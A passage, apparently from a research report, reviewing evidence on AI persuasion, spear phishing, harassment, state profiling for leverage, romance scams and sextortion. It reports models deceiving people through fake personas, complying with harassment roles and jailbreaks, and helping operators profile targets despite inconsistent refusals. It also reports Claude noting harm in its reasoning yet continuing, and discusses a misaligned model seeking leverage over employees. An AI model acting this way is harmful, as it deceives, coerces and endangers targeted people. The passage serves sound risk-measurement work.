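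Two other well-known trials also tested live dialogue without isolating how much adaptation contributed. Lin and colleagues reported in Nature in December 2025 that brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots that supplied facts did better than those that told stories. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* puts the shift in the American trials at nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes.

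Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran the other trial, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader in a chat window pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and with human persuaders, who earned money for success, 59.9 percent of the time. When the persuader was pushing a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. But Claude's lead, about 13 points on the first question, shrank by about a point with each further question, while the human persuaders' success rate held steady. People who had seen through one of Claude's deceptive arguments complied much less afterwards, which didn't happen with human persuaders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and ten questions is a short interaction,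 but the decline is a reason not to assume that a model which is more persuasive in a first exchange can sustain trust over weeks.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the effect of longer contact. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. Those who already used an AI assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

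The covert chatbot failed largely because it had too few chances to bring up the policy, which it never mentioned to 40 percent of its users. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it was only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. This counts heavily against the fear that a familiar assistant could quietly shift a population's politics. It is less reassuring about a fake romantic partner or a manipulative colleague, who can raise any subject and return to it every day.

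### Model size, training and information

If tailoring adds so little, other factors must explain why some models are more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points to its effect on opinions. Training done after this initial stage can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.50 points.

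The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the more successful method, a second model, called a reward model, chose from at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, picking the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.32 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised the smallest of them, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Monitoring only the largest commercial models would therefore miss some of the most persuasive ones.

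The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare request to be persuasive, and it beat storytelling and appeals to moral values. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, down from 78 percent. The errors seem to be a by-product, because telling one large model to fabricate evidence produced more false claims without significantly changing how persuasive it was.

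Results from newer models complicate this account. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In one, they gave the same instruction to four models. It made little difference to Claude and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The models did well without it. On immigration, they moved support by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate.

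### Why the findings on tailoring conflict

Much of the conflict between Salvi and colleagues' large figure and Hackenburg and colleagues' small one arises because they measure different things. The large figure compares a tailored model with an untailored human, while the small one compares the same model with and without tailoring. Salvi and colleagues' debates also included only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, far too few to detect an effect of half a point on a 100-point scale.

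How much personalisation adds depends on what counts as personalisation. Two conservative women of fifty may oppose the same policy for unrelated reasons, so a model given only their age, gender and politics has little information about how to convince either. In a conversation, even an "untailored" model soon gets a person's reasons from her replies, so a profile adds less. Those replies can't fully explain why profiles add so little, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit even for written messages, where the model had no replies to use.

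The effect of personalisation looks much larger when the personal facts concern a choice the person has to make. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI adviser gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence, but fitted its arguments to some users' circumstances. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their decision from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. Those users did not rate the adviser as more trustworthy or more intelligent, but they did report that it had influenced them more, so awareness of tailoring may not be enough to protect people from it. The effect is probably larger than in politics because a person's circumstances often bear on what she should choose for herself, but are rarely a good reason to change her mind about immigration.

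Results also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) studied everyday decisions and found that the cues that changed how much an assistant persuaded people did not detectably change how much they relied on it. A trial that measures only persuasion could easily contradict one that measures only reliance.

### Spear phishing

Phishing is fraudulent email that tries to get its recipient to click a link or give away a password. Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient. Spear phishing provides the best evidence on whether tailoring a message changes what people do, because researchers can send harmless imitations to real inboxes and count the clicks.

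Early work mainly showed that models make personalisation cheap. Julian Hazell had a model write emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, using their Wikipedia pages, for a few cents each. He never sent them, so the exercise didn't show whether they would work. In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues did send emails, to 101 volunteers. Among recipients of fully automated, tailored emails, 54 percent clicked a link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails. The ordinary emails were existing generic messages, not untailored ones by the same model, so the effect of tailoring can't be separated from that of better writing.

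Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, came closer to separating the effect of personalisation from that of fluent writing. They ran their trial inside the compulsory security training of a German university with 7,741 employees. Software searched the web for each email address, and small language models condensed the results into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email, often about a conference or a collaboration. Of the employees who received a personalised email, 10.0 percent clicked, compared with 3.7 percent for a generic email written by GPT-4o and 4.1 percent for a generic one written by a human. Since the two generic emails did about equally well, fluent writing alone seems to have added nothing.

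The researchers conclude that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but the groups were not alike. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing. Only 3.2 percent of these people clicked on GPT-4o's generic email, a lower rate than among employees with a public profile, and none of them received a tailored one. The fairer comparison is among employees with a public profile, a few hundred of whom received a generic email instead:

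| Public information about the employee | Clicks on tailored email | Clicks on generic email by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| Extensive | 6.3% | 5.6% |

On average, the tailored emails drew about one and a half times as many clicks as the generic ones. Each of the three generic groups had only about 100 people, so this ratio is rough. The generic email also differed in subject, inviting staff to take part in a survey. An invitation to speak at a conference might attract more clicks than a survey whether or not it mentions the recipient's research.

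More information did not make the emails more effective. When the profile was long, the models tended to paraphrase it and lose the specific details. A human expert who worked from the same kind of web results, with five minutes to read and two to write, got clicks from 24.2 percent of 99 recipients. This kind of information can therefore be used considerably more effectively than these small models used it, and stronger models would probably do better. All the employees knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate.

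Even these weak models made the emails cheaper to produce. Each email cost less than three cents and took about 45 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with about half an hour of skilled work for the human expert. At a 10 percent click rate, an attacker would pay roughly 30 cents per click. An attacker who can afford to email everyone has little reason to use a human writer, even though a human would do better per email.

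*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a survey in which participants judged AI-written phishing emails with four levels of workplace detail. They found the most detailed emails the most convincing and were more willing to click on them, but details that were wrong, vague or out of place made them suspicious. The survey measured only what participants said they would do, and only the most detailed emails mentioned a coworker, so the coworker's name may account for much of the effect. Among participants who said they would not click, reporting the email became less common relative to deleting it as the detail increased. That also helps an attacker who makes repeated attempts, because each report brings him closer to being stopped.

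### From arguments to threats

None of these trials used threats, and a personal fact serves a different purpose in a threat than in an argument. Suppose a blackmailer says he will send a woman's pictures to her family, and his letter names her sister and the town where the sister lives. These details show that he could do what he says, which helps to meet Nozick's condition that the target finds the threat credible. They do not make paying him any more reasonable in principle. Trials of political persuasion do not measure how credible a threat is, so the half-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found is a poor guide to what the same facts would add to a blackmail letter.

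Phishing is a closer parallel, because there too a correct detail serves as evidence, suggesting that the sender really is a colleague or a conference organiser. In a threat, the value of a detail depends on who could have known it. Anyone can look up where a victim works, but a genuine quotation from her private messages shows that the sender has had access to them, and a model can't produce one through writing skill alone. It can, however, gather public facts and present them as if they came from a private source. A victim who doesn't realise how much about her is public may take an accurate list of her relatives as proof that someone has broken into her phone, when the sender is bluffing and has no real leverage.

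Tailoring by demographic group probably carries over least from persuasion to threats. It has little effect on opinions, and a threat does not need to appeal to anyone's values, although knowing that someone belongs to a strict religious community might help a blackmailer choose what to threaten. A psychological profile could also help by suggesting what a person fears most. The existing trials matched messages to people's personalities to make products and policies attractive, so they are weak evidence about whether such matching would make a threat more frightening.

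In extortion, the blackmailer has to adapt as soon as the victim replies. She may ask for proof, plead poverty or stall, and the blackmailer has to respond without exposing a bluff. The persuasion trials offer only limited guidance on how well models would do this. The models' advantage over expert humans came from the volume of information they supplied, and a victim deciding whether to pay does not need a long list of facts.

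An increase in well-researched threats would mainly show that models had made personal information easier to find and use. That would be relevant to the risk of a misaligned model seeking leverage over an employee, because the model would also need to find and use such information. The increase would be much weaker evidence that models had become better at changing minds. Threats that succeed using only public facts would be better evidence of this, because they are bluffs.

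## Harassment and intimidation at scale

A harasser can harm people without changing their minds, so persuasion trials are a poor guide to what language models add to harassment. The usual fear is that models will increase the scale of harassment, which can mean that one attacker goes after more targets, that he sends more messages to each, or that people who could not have mounted an attack before can now do so.

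Reaching more targets matters most to attackers who need only a few to respond, such as recruiters or extortionists. Sending more messages to one target makes her life worse but requires no insight into her. Models increase the number of attackers mainly where an attack used to take skill or staff, such as writing in a foreign language or compiling files on hundreds of people. They make less difference where the attack was already easy, such as insulting a neighbour in one's own language.

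### The cost of a thousand messages

Sending the same message a thousand times has long been almost free, but filters and targets can easily recognise the copies. Writing varied messages used to take time. If a person needs two minutes to write a 60-word message, a thousand of them take about 33 hours, or $500 of labour at $15 an hour. For a language model, the same 60,000 words are about 80,000 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for text. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost 80 cents. Prices differ widely between models, but even at $50 per million the messages would cost $4, and someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer pays only for electricity.

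Researching each recipient adds little to the cost. At the per-email cost in Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial, a thousand individually researched emails would cost under $30, while their human expert would have needed about 500 hours for the same number.

Writing is only part of the cost of a campaign. The attacker also needs accounts or phone numbers, and has to replace them as platforms and targets block them. If writing makes up half the total cost, generating the text for free only halves the total. Evidence from propaganda suggests that delivery can matter much more than wording. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russia-linked network that generated seven tweets from a single prompt, six of which investigators later found on X. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, drew more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed,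 from an account with 827 followers, drew 57.

A harasser can reach his audience more easily than a propagandist can, because he needs only one reader. If she is a journalist or runs a business, she probably has a public address that she can't abandon.

### Why volume alone does harm

A thousand insults take up a reader's time, even though a thousand weak arguments may not change her opinion. At ten seconds each, the insults take her nearly three hours to read. She can't safely ignore them, because any one might contain a real threat or show that the sender knows where she lives.

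Repeated contact of this kind doesn't require a language model. Percy Bryant, who was sentenced to 80 months in a cyberstalking case, called his victim about 600 times in one week, according to prosecutors quoted in KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026). That averages about one call every 17 minutes.

A model can easily vary the wording of harassing messages so that they don't obviously come from one source. Sent from many accounts, these messages can convince a woman that hundreds of people hate her. That belief is false, so the campaign as a whole manipulates her even if no single message does. But the deception takes little skill, because it depends mostly on the number of accounts.

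Harm to the target probably rises more slowly than the number of messages. After the first few hundred, she may ask a friend to read her mail, set up a filter or close her account. Any of these steps cuts off much of the attacker's access to her, but closing the account also achieves his goal if he wanted to silence her.

### A simulated harasser and victim

A harasser can use a model to write abuse at scale only if the model complies. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, which first appeared in October 2025, to measure how readily models comply. They gave one copy of a model the role of harasser and a goal, such as making the other person afraid, and gave another copy the role of victim. The two exchanged messages for up to ten turns, starting from material based on real abusive posts on Twitter and Instagram.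 A separate model then checked each turn for refusals and for eight kinds of harassment.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which runs on the company's servers. In the baseline condition, the harasser received only its role and goal. The table shows how many conversations contained each kind of abuse within the first five turns:

| Kind of abuse | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
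|---|---|---|
| Any harassment | 39.4% | 63.8% |
| Insults | 26.6% | 50.6% |
| Hostile or vulgar argument | 15.7% | 38.8% |
| Threats or blackmail | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Sexual harassment | 0.6% | 0.5% |

When the researchers attacked the two models' safeguards, the most effective attacks raised the share of conversations with any harassment above 95 percent for each model.

Llama produced harassment more often in the baseline, but Gemini produced threats in more than three times as many conversations. A single harassment score would therefore make Llama look worse, which would mislead anyone concerned about coercion. Llama's insults fell from 41 percent of first turns to 13 percent of fifth turns, while Gemini's rose slightly, from 8 to 11 percent, so a test that stopped after one message would have exaggerated the difference between the models.

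The benchmark scores the text, not its effect on a person. The victim was a program, so nobody felt afraid or stopped posting, and a clumsy insult counted as much as a frightening one. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. When Padhi and colleagues compared a model's ratings of their synthetic conversations with those of three human raters, agreement ranged from 69 to 80 percent.

The harasser had instructions to harass, so the results measure how often the models followed those instructions, not how often they would become abusive without them. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and current models may refuse such a role much more or less often.

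The benchmark is even weaker as evidence about manipulation. Human annotators read a sample of conversations and judged whether the harasser tried to manipulate or deceive the victim, not whether it succeeded. Their answers did not differ detectably between versions of the models. Almost any language model can write an insult, so a harassment score mainly reflects how well a developer has trained the model to refuse.

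### Looking for leverage

State-linked operators often want to know what a particular person fears or needs, and this information is harder to produce than insults. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several operations linked to China in which operators used the company's model, Claude, to find this information.

One operator was interested in Uyghurs in Syria, particularly members of Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. He used Claude to turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment. He singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Although a model can identify these relatives, Anthropic notes that only someone working with China's domestic security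 services could act on this leverage.

The operator then tried to recruit informants, offering to pay for reports on the units. Claude planned the approach over several days, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic for the operator, who knew no Arabic, and translated the replies as they came in. It also played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. This case is unusually close to the threat model in which an AI system recruits outsiders, since it involved finding people under strain, offering them money and adapting to their answers. But a person chose the aim and supervised the work, and Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform.

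The same operator planned a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the Uyghur Post. The campaign would have used bot accounts, mass complaints to platforms and efforts to portray the journalists as fronts for foreign interests.

In another operation, one operator compiled files on senior Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. The files followed a template with entries for each person's China-related activities, scandals and *zhuashou*, a term for leverage that translates roughly as "grab handle". The scandals could be used for blackmail, but collecting them is a research task, and doing it well does not show that a model could write a persuasive threat.

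A third set of accounts belonged to people linked to China's local police and state security. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The proposed measures included stopping people from filing petitions, calling them in for coercive talks and monitoring their movements and communications. Another user in this group asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

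Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It refused to help the operator in the Syrian case with covert interrogation or creating fake personas on a large scale, but it profiled his targets' weaknesses. In one of the police-linked cases, it complied over many sessions. Two Iranian units found that it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often agreed to build the surveillance software they needed.

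Much of this work consisted of translating, summarising and filling in templates, which can look harmless when each request arrives separately. A benchmark that openly instructs a model to harass someone does not test whether the model will help with such requests, so a model could score well and still be very useful to a secret police force.

Anthropic found similar profiling by other governments. One of the Iranian units claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in one year. An operation that the company linked to United Arab Emirates officials compiled dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. In Mali, a lone consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not disable it. Developers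 can see only what happens on their own services, so their reports will miss much of this activity.

### Intimidation of dissidents

Such profiling can precede large-scale harassment, as OpenAI found when it investigated a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in other provinces, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics.

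According to the user, operators spread a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian and photographs of a gravestone. They also sent terrorist images to the owner of a pro-Taiwan account and posed as American immigration officials to warn another dissident that their public statements were illegal. Inside China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. OpenAI could not verify everything, but it found online activity that matched some of the claims, including August 2023 posts about Jie's supposed death.

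Little of this required a language model. The user had ChatGPT edit documents about the campaigns, but the posts OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models. The user said the teams used other models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and that AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. But the most frightening tactics depended on police powers, so a private harasser with the same models could not copy them.

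The effects are hard to judge. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. That is close to complete failure as propaganda, but shares and comments are the wrong measure of harassment, because an abusive reply reaches its intended audience as soon as the target reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up. These claims are plausible, but he was reporting on his own organisation's success, and three of the targets he named were still active at the end of November 2025.

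One of the three, Hui Bo, had lost some of his reach. Operators said they had posted abusive replies to him, provoked him into arguing and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account, but not why. If the complaints led to the restriction, the operators mainly deceived X's moderation system. Such a system can be easier to fool than a person, so fooling it is poor evidence that a model could manipulate someone who is wary.

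### Stalkers and chatbots

A private stalker has no colleagues or police powers, so a chatbot might make more of a difference to him. In the best-documented case, however, the chatbot allegedly encouraged the stalker. Brett Dadig of Pennsylvania pleaded guilty in March 2026 to cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats against 11 women. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), he harassed them in person, by phone, on social media and on his podcast, and the indictment detailed how he relied on a chatbot's advice while doing so.

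404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* reports that the women had to miss work and move home, and that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". But the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him comes from Dadig himself, as Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* makes clear. According to TribLive, his lawyer told the court that he was severely mentally ill at the time. In October 2026, WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* reported his prison sentence.

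If ChatGPT did encourage Dadig, it influenced the stalker himself, which is a different danger from AI-written threats. In one respect it is closer to the manipulation researchers fear, because it involves repeated contact with someone who trusts the model. Still, nobody can tell from this case what he would have done without a chatbot.

In another case, OpenAI alerted the FBI to Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who had used ChatGPT to plan his former girlfriend's murder, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) reports that he had also pursued her through social media and called her from different numbers. He received eight years' probation. His harassment used ordinary phone calls, and investigators learned of the murder plan only because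 he described it to a service that monitors its users. They would not have had that evidence if he had used a model running on his own computer.

Prosecutors have mostly described images in cases where AI produced the abusive material itself. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Joshua Stilman of Michigan pleaded guilty to a cyberstalking charge that involved AI-generated pornography. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence to numerous victims. The Take It Down Act is an American law against publishing intimate images without consent. These crimes are weak evidence about how well a model can manipulate people, because a fabricated image can humiliate someone even if the sender doesn't understand her.

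Research on who suffers such abuse also mainly concerns images. In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), about 6 percent of the observed misuse cases involved harassment or intimidation. Most of these involved sexual images made without consent, all of women or girls, including high school students. Journalists and celebrities were also common targets. A few attackers cloned the voices of voice actors and circulated recordings in which the actors seemed to read out their own home addresses. The figures are old and count only incidents that became public. Abusive text sent privately to a journalist is much less likely to become public than a fake image that circulates around a school, so the true share of text could be considerably higher.

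### Documented use and measured uplift

These cases document that attackers use models. Measuring uplift would require comparing these attackers with similar ones who had no model, by how many people each group reached and how badly those people suffered. Neither the companies' reports nor the court cases include such a comparison.

A rise in stalking cases that mention chatbots would not by itself show that chatbots help stalkers. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so many stalkers will have used one whether or not it helped them, and investigators increasingly know to look for the logs. Online harassment was also very common before chatbots. Padhi and colleagues cite a 2021 Pew survey in which roughly 40 percent of American adults reported experiencing it, and 25 percent described it as severe.

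Anthropic's account of the Chinese operation against religious leaders comes closest to measuring uplift. A unit that once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This is a large saving in labour, but the figures measure output rather than harm. A file on a bishop hurts him only if someone acts on it, and models do little to increase the number of officers available to visit his relatives. However, models could make intimidation more selective by helping police identify the people who are easiest to pressure.

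OpenAI also reports that in mid-October 2025, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal may still have made the campaign less effective. The posts OpenAI found had almost no engagement, and by the user's own count, platforms removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

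An organisation with hundreds of staff and access to several other models is the attacker least likely to need ChatGPT. Uplift should be easier to detect among people who work alone and lack an essential skill, such as a recruiter who cannot speak his targets' language.

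## Sextortion, romance scams and data extortion

Many people who commit sextortion work alone or with a few friends, using little more than a phone. They have to convince a stranger in another country that they are someone else, and a language model might help with that.

Sextortion usually has two phases. In the trust phase, the offender poses as an attractive stranger and persuades the victim to send a sexual image. In the threat phase, the offender demands money and threatens to release the image. The FBI defines financially motivated sextortion in much the same way, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026).

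FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), an investigation with the Associated Press (AP), describes one case from both sides. A teenage boy sent a nude photo to someone he thought was a girl. The recipient was Ayomide, a Nigerian student in his early twenties, who threatened to post the photo to the boy's family, friends and boss. The boy said he paid $500, and Ayomide told him that the blackmail was not over.

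By then the boy no longer believed that the girl existed. The deception had already collapsed, and the threat worked anyway because Ayomide had the photo. The trust phase requires manipulation, while the threat phase rests mainly on leverage. (Some manipulation can return later, if the offender lets the victim think that one more payment will settle the matter.)

A model could help in the trust phase by keeping a false identity consistent, matching the target's writing style and holding many conversations at once. In the threat phase, the victim only has to understand the message and believe it. Evidence that models help offenders win trust would therefore be more relevant to catastrophic manipulation than evidence that models help them write threats.

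### Winning trust

The most detailed study of how scammers use language models to gain a victim's trust is about investment fraud against adults. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five scam victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work, most of them as victims of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

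The scam begins with mass messages to strangers, continues with weeks of building trust and ends with the victim handing over money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages, mostly typing messages from a playbook. Gressel and colleagues treat this as the share of the work models could readily take over, although one division may not be typical. Managers gave the final stage to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

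From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, and all 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish drafts, translate, and suggest replies based on a victim's earlier messages. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to chat with several victims at once. None reported that a model ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said the main reason was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

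Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment over WhatsApp to test whether a model could do this stage alone. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each one to chat with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and planning. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. Participants did not learn that one partner was an AI until the end.

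Much of the engineering went into disguising how the model normally replied. Software split long replies into short messages, added small typos and waited a few minutes before answering. After a long silence, the agent checked whether the participant seemed open to more conversation and, if so, sent a light message to restart it. It also kept a summary of each day's chat so it could refer to what the participant had told it.

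Participants trusted the AI agent more than the human partner (*p* = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded with 46 percent of participants, compared with 18 percent for the human.

The result on trust is fairly convincing for such a small study, because the same people rated both partners. The compliance figures are much weaker evidence. About ten people installed the app the agent recommended and four installed the human's, but the agent recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game. Some participants may have preferred the productivity tool. Even if the apps had been identical, the difference would reach the usual threshold for significance on an exact test only if everyone who installed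 the human's app had also installed the agent's.

The human partners were also not real scammers. They chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, without months of practice or the threat of a beating for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues expect that a syndicate's workers would do better.

Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI agent, and several praised how positive and attentive it was. One called its company "almost addictive". The agent may have earned more trust by showing more interest and being more available, without any special insight into the person. This would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models' advantage over expert debaters disappeared when the models had to write at human length and speed. But patience is as useful as insight to a scammer, and it would be to a misaligned model that spent months cultivating an employee.

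Some participants suspected that the agent was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. It even recovered from forgetting a participant's name. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight and compare the participants with scam victims who recognise the warning signs only afterwards. The result also suggests that anyone with reason to look could have noticed the signs, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model could deceive its developer's staff.

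The experiment also did not test whether participants would make a large sacrifice. Installing a free app takes a minute, while a victim of romance baiting may lose tens of thousands of dollars. Participants had also agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas many real targets stop replying after the first few messages. The study does show that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for seven days and end the week more trusted than a lightly trained person.

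### Friendly messages and safety filters

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether existing safeguards would stop such an agent. They gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and asked each model five questions about whether it was an AI, 20 times each. None of the replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

Content filters did no better. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations for each of three scams, including romance baiting and a tax scam. The romance-baiting conversations each spanned a week and ended before anyone asked for money. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 percent of the tax scam conversations, which use urgent and threatening language, but only 2.0 percent of the romance-baiting ones. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent of the romance-baiting conversations, every time for an innocent remark, such as an affectionate joke about the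 victim's awkwardness that it classified as harassment.

The filters had little to detect because the messages were kind. Counting abusive messages would be a poor way to judge the danger of manipulation for the same reason, since the count could fall every year while models became better at winning trust.

By 2026 at least one business had automated this kind of conversation. Anthropic reports that an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Users in the United States paid for the messages they sent, so the studio profited from keeping them talking.

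About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people the studio had hired as gig workers. They handled the video calls and social media follows that Claude could not, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real too. Their messages were partly automated, with a second model proposing three replies and the worker tapping one. The system also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

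Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or at most about seven a day for each user. That average is closer to casual chat than to courtship, though some users must have exchanged far more. Users were also buying small top-ups rather than investing their savings. The case shows that a model can coordinate thousands of deceptive conversations, which is one of the abilities an AI would need in catastrophic threat models. It provides no evidence that the personas could get anyone to make a large sacrifice.

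Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Its instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the operator was charging people under false pretences. In a few exchanges, some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still didn't refuse.

### Threats from a script

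Reports of sextortion are rising quickly. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, had received more than 40,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors by August 2026, compared with 50,000 in all of 2025, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). If the pace continues, the total for 2026 will be 60,000 to 70,000, a rise of 20 to 40 percent.

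Language models improved over the same period, but the rise has other possible causes. Last year TikTok began to let users exchange images in direct messages, and reports of financial sextortion on the platform then rose sharply, according to a Canadian hotline's data. The figures also depend on what platforms can detect, so reports can fall even as the crime increases. End-to-end encryption prevents a platform from reading its users' messages, and NCMEC says the spread of encryption contributed to a 19 percent drop in reports in 2024.

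Sextortion was already growing and causing serious harm before chatbots became popular. Researchers cited by FRONTLINE say that nearly 15 percent of American middle and high school students now report having been victims, triple the share of a decade ago. The FBI received more than 13,000 reports involving minors between October 2021 and March 2023, and linked the schemes to at least 20 suicides. EconoTimes reports that in December 2026 the U.S. Justice Department described the cases of four American boys who died after offenders sextorted them. The first died in March 2021 and the last on November 19, 2022, eleven days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

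Offenders also didn't have to write their own threats, because blackmail scripts and tips circulate openly online and among friends in Nigeria, where the FBI has traced many of the cases. Ayomide learned the method from his friends, and other beginners join groups in which an experienced scammer trains them for a share of the proceeds. A model can do little to improve the threat itself when an offender already has a real image and a free script that works.

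A model could still make offenders more productive by handling victims' replies or translating a script for a new country, and organised criminals are well placed to use one. The charity International Justice Mission traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, three of the countries where Gressel and colleagues identified suspected romance-baiting sites. If compounds apply the same tools to sextortion, the share of people they coax into sending an image may change before the share who pay does.

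### Bluffing by email

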